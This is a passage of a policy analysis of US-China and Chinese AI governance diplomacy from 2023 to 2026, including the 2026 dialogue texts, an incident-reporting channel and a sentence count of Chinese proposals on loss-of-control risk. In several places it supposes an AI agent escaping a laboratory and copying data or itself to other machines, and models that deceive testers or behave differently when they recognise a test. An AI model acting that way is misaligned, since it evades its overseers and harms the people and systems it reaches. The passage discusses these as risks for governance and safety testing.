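According to the account on the website of China's State Council, the talks covered the risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern". Officials discussed remedies for the risks as well as ways to promote AI's development. China wanted the technology to be "beneficial, safe and fair", the three adjectives the Foreign Ministry later used for WAICO, and it backed the UN as the main channel for governance. Chinese officials also protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector.

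Washington described the meeting as being about the safety of advanced systems, while Beijing described it as being about governance, with risk as one topic among several. American recollections are consistent with this. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the article that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal for limits on a capability as "a trap".

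This account comes from the American side and doesn't describe all Chinese opinion. Four months after Geneva, TC260 published its scenario in which a future AI seizes control from humans. The Cyberspace Administration, which guided that work, had sent officials to Geneva. Chinese specialists therefore took the danger seriously enough to list it at home, even if their diplomats would not discuss it with Americans who were restricting chip sales.

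The United States eventually got the wording it wanted on nuclear weapons. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, an official at the US National Security Council, said that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces during the Geneva talks in May, The Washington Times (2024) reported. That November, Xi affirmed in an agreed text that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule is narrow and need not contradict China's earlier refusal.

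The Geneva meeting ended without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement, according to China-US Focus. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, called the results of the bilateral talks "modest".

### Two summits in 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance for the sake of human civilisation and common welfare, but he did not mention risk.

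For months neither the United States nor China explained what their AI dialogue would cover. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details. The *Washington Examiner*, citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US side. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

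By September, expectations were higher. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the US and China to seriously discuss the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the leaders' agenda to fears of catastrophe.

The first exchange took place on 20 September, during trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers it in one sentence at the end. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, led the US side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The qualification is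 needed because the Geneva meeting had also been a "first".

The choice of trade officials could affect what the dialogue discusses. The foreign ministry and security officials had a large part in the 2024 talks. In 2026 the people responsible for AI risk were also negotiating tariffs and chip sales, and Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. This makes it easier to exchange a safety commitment for access to hardware, and for the talks to turn from safety to chips, as they reportedly did in Geneva.

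On 24 September, the two presidents' positions were nearly the reverse of those in 2024. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claimed that China agreed with him, and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". In their talks, Xi also proposed jointly guarding against the misuse of AI.

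American officials were still less dismissive than their president. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

### One agreement, three versions

China and the United States published the results separately on 26 September. AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Chinese-language text is Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

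| Element | White House | China, official English | China, Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | "agree on the establishment" | 同意建立, "agree to establish" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话, "China-US AI dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益, the same |
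| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月, "November this year" |
| Incident channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件, "AI incidents" |

The English versions share so much phrasing that the two governments almost certainly worked from a common draft. The largest difference is that the US version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能, not 超级智能 (superintelligence). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every sort. The US wording therefore does not mean that China agreed to discuss AI that far exceeds human abilities, which is what safety researchers mean by "superintelligence".

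The Chinese and American versions differ in substance on when the next meeting will take place. The Chinese text says 下次对话将于今年11月举行 ("the next dialogue will be held in November this year"). China's official English version keeps the month but has "exchange" for "dialogue". The White House changed "in" to "by", so a meeting in October would also fit its version. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) repeated the American wording. China's commitment was more definite on this point, and it placed the exchange in the month when both presidents planned to attend a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

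All three versions mention "risks" without specifying them. They do not mention loss of control, catastrophe or human control, though Xi had used the phrase "human control" in public two days earlier. They also contain no clause on sovereignty or technological monopoly, which is unusual for a Chinese text on AI. The text is short enough for each side to interpret it according to its own priorities.

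### The incident channel and the November exchange

The channel is the most practical result. In Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a Tsinghua University scholar warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Suppose an AI agent being tested in a Chinese laboratory escapes and starts copying data from an American port operator, and American officials see an intrusion from China. A quick warning from China that the agent is out of control, with the technical details needed to block it, could prevent retaliation.

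Before a government could send that message, the laboratory would have to notice the escape and report it. Officials would then have to judge the incident serious and admit a failure to their main rival. Bessent's proposal covered incidents related to national security, while the published texts refer only to "AI incidents", so it is unclear whether harm to a private company would qualify. The Chinese word 事件 (*shijian*) is equally broad and can mean an attack, an accident or a leak.

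In late September the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian proposed an agenda for the November China–US dialogue on AI in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person close to the Chinese negotiators had told the account that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues at the next meeting. The account wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to "serious loss of control" (严重失控). It also proposed that they agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if a government fails to report. Finally, it wanted China to take a full part in discussions on AI and more countries to be heard.

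The request for consequences goes further than China's own international proposals, which contain no duty to report an incident. But the account is a well-informed commentator, and its agenda does not commit the government.

American specialists were more cautious. At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which each side would start with limited information about a few incidents, some of it already public, and add more later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. His examples were testing for loss of control, building secure sandboxes, and evaluating models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control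 was not yet a suitable model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

Sheehan's examples overlap heavily with the disobedient models in TC260's third Framework, published three weeks earlier. Technical experts from the two countries could therefore compare tests using lists each side has already drawn up, without either side first having to accept the other's definition of catastrophe.

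EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (17 November 2026) reported that Bessent expected the talks to address the safety of advanced AI. He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

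In a Caixin essay on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from reporting accidents to preventing them. Caixin still described the exchange as planned for November. It is unclear whether officials met in the last week of the month, and neither government is known to have published a result by early December.

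### Who supplies the safety language

The table lists the texts by date. For the meetings that produced only readouts, it covers the points the governments chose to publish.

| Text | Loss of control or catastrophe | Human control | Sovereignty or monopoly | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, May 2024 | Risks in general | No | Compatible national rules | Invitations to each other's AI conferences |
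| US, Geneva, May 2024 | US: risks of "advanced AI systems"; China: "risks of AI" | No | China: UN as main channel, protest at US restrictions | None |
| Russia, May 2024 | No | Only through the 2023 Initiative | Only through the 2023 Initiative | Regular consultations |
| African governments, September 2024 | Risks in general | No | UN as main channel | Cooperation under a three-year plan |
| UK, May 2025 | Not among the agreed points | Not among the agreed points | UN digital compact | Further communication |
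| US, Beijing, May 2026 | No | No | No | A dialogue between governments |
| US, Washington, September 2026 | "Risks and benefits" | No, though Xi said it beside Trump | No | Exchange in November; incident channel |

China's partners may be the ones writing the safety language in these statements. The American cases support this reading. American officials raised runaway AI in Geneva and pressed for a rule on AI and nuclear weapons until China accepted one. Two years later, they also proposed the notification mechanism. Frontier risk did not appear in statements with partners that had other interests, such as Russia and the African governments.

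Events in Washington count against this reading. Xi spoke of human control in front of a president who had just rejected new guardrails, so there China supplied the language and its partner did not want it. The phrase is missing from the agreed points, either because the Americans refused it or because the Chinese delegation never asked for it. The negotiating drafts would show which, but neither government has published them.

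Another reading, that China accepts safety language wherever it concedes little by doing so, explains only part of its behavior. It explains why China agrees so readily to general words about risk and to dialogues without a fixed agenda, but not why the Chinese readout from Geneva omitted runaway AI, when mentioning it would have conceded almost nothing. The reading is also too easy to apply afterwards, since almost anything a government has signed can look like a small concession in hindsight.

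The two firmest results, the nuclear statement and the incident channel, suggest a narrower explanation. Both came from American proposals and apply equally to the two countries, and neither restricts what Chinese companies may train or sell. A reporting duty with deadlines would be a harder test, because China would have to disclose its laboratories' failures within hours to the US government, which restricts their access to chips. China's domestic guidelines already tell companies to notify regulators about incidents, so the officials responsible for these reports should have the information.

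## How much space frontier risk gets, 2023 to 2026

China's own proposals are better evidence of how much room Beijing gives frontier risk than texts it negotiates with another government, because the partner also shapes the wording. The 2023 Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the capacity-building plan of 2024, the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's speech of July 2026 together contain 178 sentences on AI policy. One sentence, in Xi's speech, names loss of control, and none mentions a catastrophe or a threat to human survival. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of sentences on safety of any kind fell from 43 percent to 26 percent.

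### The counting rule

The count uses the official English versions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Initiative, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office the Declaration, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs the 2025 plan. The other two are China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) and the full text of the speech by Xi. Each sentence goes into one of five classes:

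- Development and access: AI's benefits and uses, research, infrastructure, training and open source, and also its effects on jobs and energy use.
- Sovereignty and fairness: sovereignty, equal rights, exclusive groups, cultural diversity, the UN, and who takes part in governing AI.
- General safety: privacy, bias, misuse, ethics, regulation and testing, and any mention of "risks" or "security" that goes no further.
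- Human control: people must control AI or make the decisions, or AI must be humanity's tool.
- Catastrophic or loss-of-control risk: the sentence names loss of control, a catastrophe or a threat to human survival.

To repeat the count:

1. Split the text at full stops and question marks.
2. Leave out whatever says nothing about AI policy, such as headings, greetings, history, proverbs and phrases that only introduce what follows.
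3. Look for the wording of the catastrophic class, then for that of the human-control class. One clause is enough to decide the class, whatever else the sentence contains.
4. For every other sentence, list what it states or asks for and choose the class that covers most of the list. In a tie, choose the class that comes later in the list of five.

The third step and the tie-break both favour safety, so the rule is more likely to overstate than understate the space given to frontier risk.

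### One paragraph in full

Xi's second point, on safety, has five sentences in English.

| Sentence | Content | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More awareness of risk; AI that is "secure and controllable" | General safety |
| 2 | AI as "a trusted tool for humanity" | Human control |
| 3 | Attention to "inherent and secondary risks" | General safety |
| 4 | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; prevention of abuse; AI "always under human control" | Human control |
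| 5 | Opposition to stretching national security and putting one country's security above others' | Sovereignty and fairness |

The first sentence stays in the general safety category because "controllable" can mean several things besides human command. The fourth is the clearest example of how inclusive the rule is. It is mostly about regulation and abuse, and counts as human control only because of its last clause.

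The third sentence is the hardest to classify. The rule is based on wording, and this sentence names no particular risk. A reader who knows TC260's Framework could argue that Xi was referring to escape from human control, which the Framework lists among "secondary" risks, but the Framework also puts effects on employment and the environment under that heading.

The sentence calling to "forestall loss of control" comes near the end of the speech. That phrase puts the sentence in the catastrophic class, although *shikong* ("loss of control") can also refer to small failures.

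### The results

The table gives the number of sentences in each class and their share of the text.

| Text | Total | Development and access | Sovereignty and fairness | General safety | Human control | Catastrophic or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, Oct 2023 | 35 | 6 (17%) | 14 (40%) | 14 (40%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | 35 | 17 (49%) | 4 (11%) | 13 (37%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
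| Capacity-building plan, Sept 2024 | 20 | 13 (65%) | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) | 0 | 0 |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | 41 | 22 (54%) | 7 (17%) | 12 (29%) | 0 | 0 |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | 47 | 21 (45%) | 14 (30%) | 9 (19%) | 2 (4%) | 1 (2%) |

The Initiative has the largest share of safety sentences. When it came out, Huang said it contained a lot of what Western observers would recognise as AI safety language, and the count supports this. But that language is mostly about privacy, bias, ethics and criminals. The largest change after 2023 was the increase in sentences about development, from a sixth of the total to about half.

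A second reader would probably move some sentences among the three larger classes. In one sentence, the Declaration asks countries to keep AI centred on people, to use it for good and to ensure equal rights in developing it. Under the rule, this counts as development by two items to one, but another reader might reasonably class it as fairness. Differences of a few percentage points between texts therefore mean little. The fall in the share of safety sentences, from 43 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2025, would remain after several such changes. The two classes nearest to frontier risk depend on particular words, so two readers should agree about them almost every time.

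### If human control counts as frontier risk

Counting only explicit mentions of loss of control and catastrophe may be too strict, because a developer who keeps AI "always under human control" has prevented loss of control even if the sentence doesn't use that term. But governments have also used the phrase about weapons and ordinary software. The next table shows how the result changes with the counting rule.

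| Rule | Initiative, 2023 | Declaration, 2024 | Capacity plan, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and catastrophe only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Human control counts too | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 0 | 0 | 3 (6%) |
| The same, without the "tool" sentence | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 0 | 0 | 2 (4%) |
| Human control counts only where it is the main subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (4%) |
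| All safety sentences | 15 (43%) | 14 (40%) | 5 (25%) | 12 (29%) | 12 (26%) |

If human control counts as frontier risk, the subject appears in 2023, is absent from the two action plans, and returns in 2026 at twice its 2023 share. If it does not, the subject first appears in 2026. Xi's speech ranks highest in the first four rows, which is some evidence of a real increase. But even the broadest rule finds only five sentences out of 178, and removing two sentences from Xi's speech would put it slightly below the Initiative.

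The fourth row excludes sentences in which only one clause is relevant. This removes the Initiative's clause on human control, because the rest of its sentence is about explainable AI, accurate data and traceable systems. It also removes the Declaration's phrase "human decision-making and supervision", which qualifies a promise to use AI against the risks of AI. None of these Chinese texts from before 2026 gives human control its own sentence.

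Safety as a whole takes up a smaller share of the 2026 speech than of the 2023 Initiative. Only the last row, which counts the few sentences closest to frontier risk, shows an increase. A search for only the word "safety" or "security" would miss this increase.

### What the safety passages ask for

Counting gives vague and precise sentences equal weight, so it helps to compare what the five texts call on governments and developers to do.

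| Measure | Initiative, 2023 | Declaration, 2024 | Capacity plan, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Xi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A system based on AI risk levels | The same, in each country according to its conditions | Risk assessment frameworks under the UN; joint assessment | A risk testing system; regular checks of public-sector AI | Not mentioned |
| Sharing information | On AI governance in general | Practices in testing, certification and regulation | The same | Information on risks and threats | Not mentioned |
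| Emergencies | "Rapid and effective response" through tiered management | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Emergency response to risks and threats | Early warning and emergency response |
| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | The same, plus hacking and malware | Not mentioned | Misuse in general | Abuse and malicious use in general |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

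The Initiative introduced testing by risk level and tiered management. The Declaration repeated the testing clause and added cybersecurity, certification, accountability for how people use AI, and public awareness of safety. It also encouraged industry to write its own "self-discipline norms". All of these measures are ordinary technology regulation, and most would apply equally to everyday AI products such as a bank's chatbot.

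The capacity-building plan has only five sentences on safety, but one goes further than any earlier Chinese proposal by calling for "joint risk assessment on AI R&D and applications". Assessing research as well as applications could mean examining a model while a company is still developing it, which is when a frontier developer would want to know whether the model deceives its testers. The plan does not specify who would take part or what they would look for. The 2025 plan also calls for risk assessment, but not for countries to carry it out jointly.

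China added more practical measures in 2025 than in any other year. Besides the measures in the table, the Action Plan calls for secure development standards and traceable AI services. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* described the plan's safety proposals as detailed but their implementation as unclear.

Xi's speech has more sentences on human control and loss of control than any of the other documents, but it drops two of the most useful measures in the 2025 plan, testing and information sharing. It adds early warning, continuous technical monitoring, and the idea that AI has "inherent" risks.

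The number of sentences a text gives to frontier risk is a poor guide to how useful it would be in an emergency. Suppose an agent escaped from a laboratory and began copying itself to machines in other countries. The 2025 plan never mentions such an event, but its arrangement for sharing threat information would help other governments find and block the agent. Xi's speech names the danger, and its early-warning system might catch the escape sooner, but the speech does not call for the country where it happened to inform others. A government preparing for such an accident would need both texts.

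### What distorts the count

How much space frontier risk gets depends most on the kind of text. A leader's speech can make broad statements about humanity, while an action plan lists work for ministries. Wang's September 2024 speech contains the words "always under human control", but the plan he announced in it does not. Premier Li Qiang's "tool" remark of July 2025 is likewise missing from the Action Plan released the same day. The two zeros in the middle of the table therefore partly reflect the type of document, since Chinese leaders kept speaking about human control in 2024 and 2025.

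Comparing Xi's speech with another speech is fairer. Wang's 2024 speech, counted by the same rule, has 43 sentences on AI policy, of which six are on general safety and one is on human control. Safety of all kinds takes up 16 percent of those sentences, against 26 percent in Xi's speech, and human control and loss of control together take up 2 percent, against 6 percent. On this comparison, safety's share was larger in 2026. The full table shows a fall since 2023 because it compares a speech with an initiative that had a clause for almost every kind of harm. However, Wang's subject was training and infrastructure for poorer countries, so some of the difference between the speeches would exist even if Chinese priorities had not changed.

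The choice of texts has a similar effect. The sample excludes another general proposal, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in September 2025. It aims to integrate AI deeply into economic and social development, so including it would very probably have lowered the 2025 safety share. If the Cyberspace Administration's initiative on AI agents replaced Xi's speech as the 2026 text, the last two columns would be empty for a third text in a row.

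Translation changes the totals because Chinese officials often write one long sentence where the English has two or three. The blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) prints the Chinese and English versions of the 2025 plan side by side, with 34 sentences in Chinese and 41 in English. Under the same rule, safety takes up 32 percent of the Chinese and 29 percent of the English. The effect is larger for the bilingual text of Xi's speech, which has 32 countable sentences in Chinese and 47 in English. The same three sentences on human control and loss of control therefore make up 9 percent of the Chinese and 6 percent of the English. The trend appears in both languages, but the exact percentages differ.

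Document length also affects the shares. One more sentence in a class would raise its share by about five percentage points in the capacity-building plan and about two in Xi's speech. For classes this small, the number of sentences is more informative than the share.

At least five of the Declaration's fourteen safety sentences repeat wording from the Initiative, including its clauses on testing by risk level, on terrorists and criminals, and on AI that others can review, monitor and trace. This repetition shows a stable position, but not new thinking about the subject. It can also lead readers to count an old text as new. China sent the full Initiative to a UN commission again in November 2025, so the human-control clause was still part of its official position even though that year's Action Plan left it out.

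### Mentioning a risk and promising to act

Counting sentences doesn't distinguish warnings from commitments. Researchers who study American policy face the same problem. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 federal documents with activity between January 2020 and January 2026. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, it measured how often the documents mention the risk and how much detail they give, including whether they describe specific measures. Most documents that mention a risk spend no more than a few sentences on it. For nearly every kind of risk, fewer than half of those documents passed the study's threshold for good coverage, so thin treatment of AI risk is not unique to China.

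A similar test for the five Chinese sentences is to ask who has to do what, and whether an outsider could tell if they had done it:

- The Initiative names who must act, since it tells R&D entities to keep AI under human control, but it does not tell them how.
- In the Declaration, an undefined "we" promises to use AI technologies against AI's risks, with people deciding and supervising.
- Xi's remark about a trusted tool asks nobody to do anything.
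- Xi's sentence on human control lists real instruments, such as laws and monitoring systems, without a standard that they must meet.
- Xi's sentence on loss of control asks for better measures and names none.

Xi's promises on development would pass this test, but none of the five would. For the next five years, he offered 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, joint AI application centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Foreign governments can check in 2031 whether China has delivered each of these. Every figure in his promises concerns access to AI.

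This contrast has an innocent explanation, since China can pay for training places by itself but needs other countries to prevent loss of control worldwide. It could still have made a checkable promise about its own companies, for example that developers would tell other governments when a model escapes a test environment. Such a promise would take one sentence and matter more than the other five together.

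### What other people have measured

Several published studies and remarks bear on the same question, and they use quite different methods.

Lu said in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come last in Chinese leaders' speeches. This is an expert's impression, and Lu gives no list of speeches to support it, but parts of it are easy to check. In Wang's 2024 speech, safety was the last of the five areas of work. In the capacity-building plan it is last among both the five visions and the ten actions. In the 2025 plan it is the tenth of thirteen points. Xi put it second of four. Safety also comes earlier in the Declaration, where it is the second of five headings, and in the Initiative, where testing and human control come fifth of eleven. However, Lu was writing about leaders, and neither of these documents is a leader's speech.

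*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), by Fudan University researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the world as a whole. It reviewed developments since 2025 and found that security issues "have relatively weakened in emphasis" as governments turned to promoting technology. The review covers policies, summits and institutions qualitatively and does not include a count. Its examples are mostly Western: the Paris and New Delhi summits, a G7 statement, and the renaming of the American and British AI safety institutes. It describes China as advancing development and security together.

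The sentence count supports the general finding of Yao et al. but not their exception for China. Safety took up a smaller share of both Chinese action plans than of the Initiative, and development took up a much larger share, so in these documents China moved in the same direction as the others. The count of speeches shows the opposite in 2026, but the Fudan team could not have included it because their report came out for the conference at which Xi spoke.

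Yao et al. also give frontier risk far more room than the government does. About six pages of their report cover risks from the technology itself, starting with loss of control during a transition to AI with general human-level abilities. They discuss AI consciousness, loss of control and deception as "black swan" events, which are rare and highly disruptive. They also want countries to agree on "unacceptable risks" and to preserve humans' power to override AI in extreme situations. The report comes from a university centre, so it does not show what officials think, but Yao et al. saw no conflict between discussing these risks at length and praising China's diplomacy.

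*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) instead mapped which words occur together in Chinese, American and European policy texts. It ranked words by eigenvector centrality, which is high when a word has links to other well-connected words. In the Chinese network, *anquan* is the central term, and so many of its neighbours concern stability that the study treats it as practically synonymous with maintaining social order. The method covers far more text than anyone could code by hand, and it does not depend on one reader's judgement about each sentence. But it pools every use of *anquan*, so a rare warning about runaway AI would be lost among hundreds of ordinary references to public order. The study is good evidence that more frequent use of *anquan* need not mean more concern about frontier AI.

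*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a review of existing research and documents, concluded that catastrophic risk had entered Chinese policy discussion only recently and through non-binding documents. It cited TC260's second Framework as its example. The five international texts were slower to address such risks, since Xi's sentence on loss of control came nearly two years after TC260's first Framework.

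The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety back further, to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous half-year. That is almost 90 papers in about the period between the Initiative and the Shanghai Declaration, neither of which names a frontier risk. Concordia AI identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of them, on subjects such as misuse in biology and chemistry and tests for "power-seeking" in language models. The total depends on which papers Concordia AI considers relevant, and it measures the work of researchers, some of whom may have no contact with diplomats.

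Concordia AI has also started measuring the models themselves. In May 2026 its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Xi's speech came between the two reports. In September the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, so officials at home were by then naming dangers that the speech covers in a single sentence.
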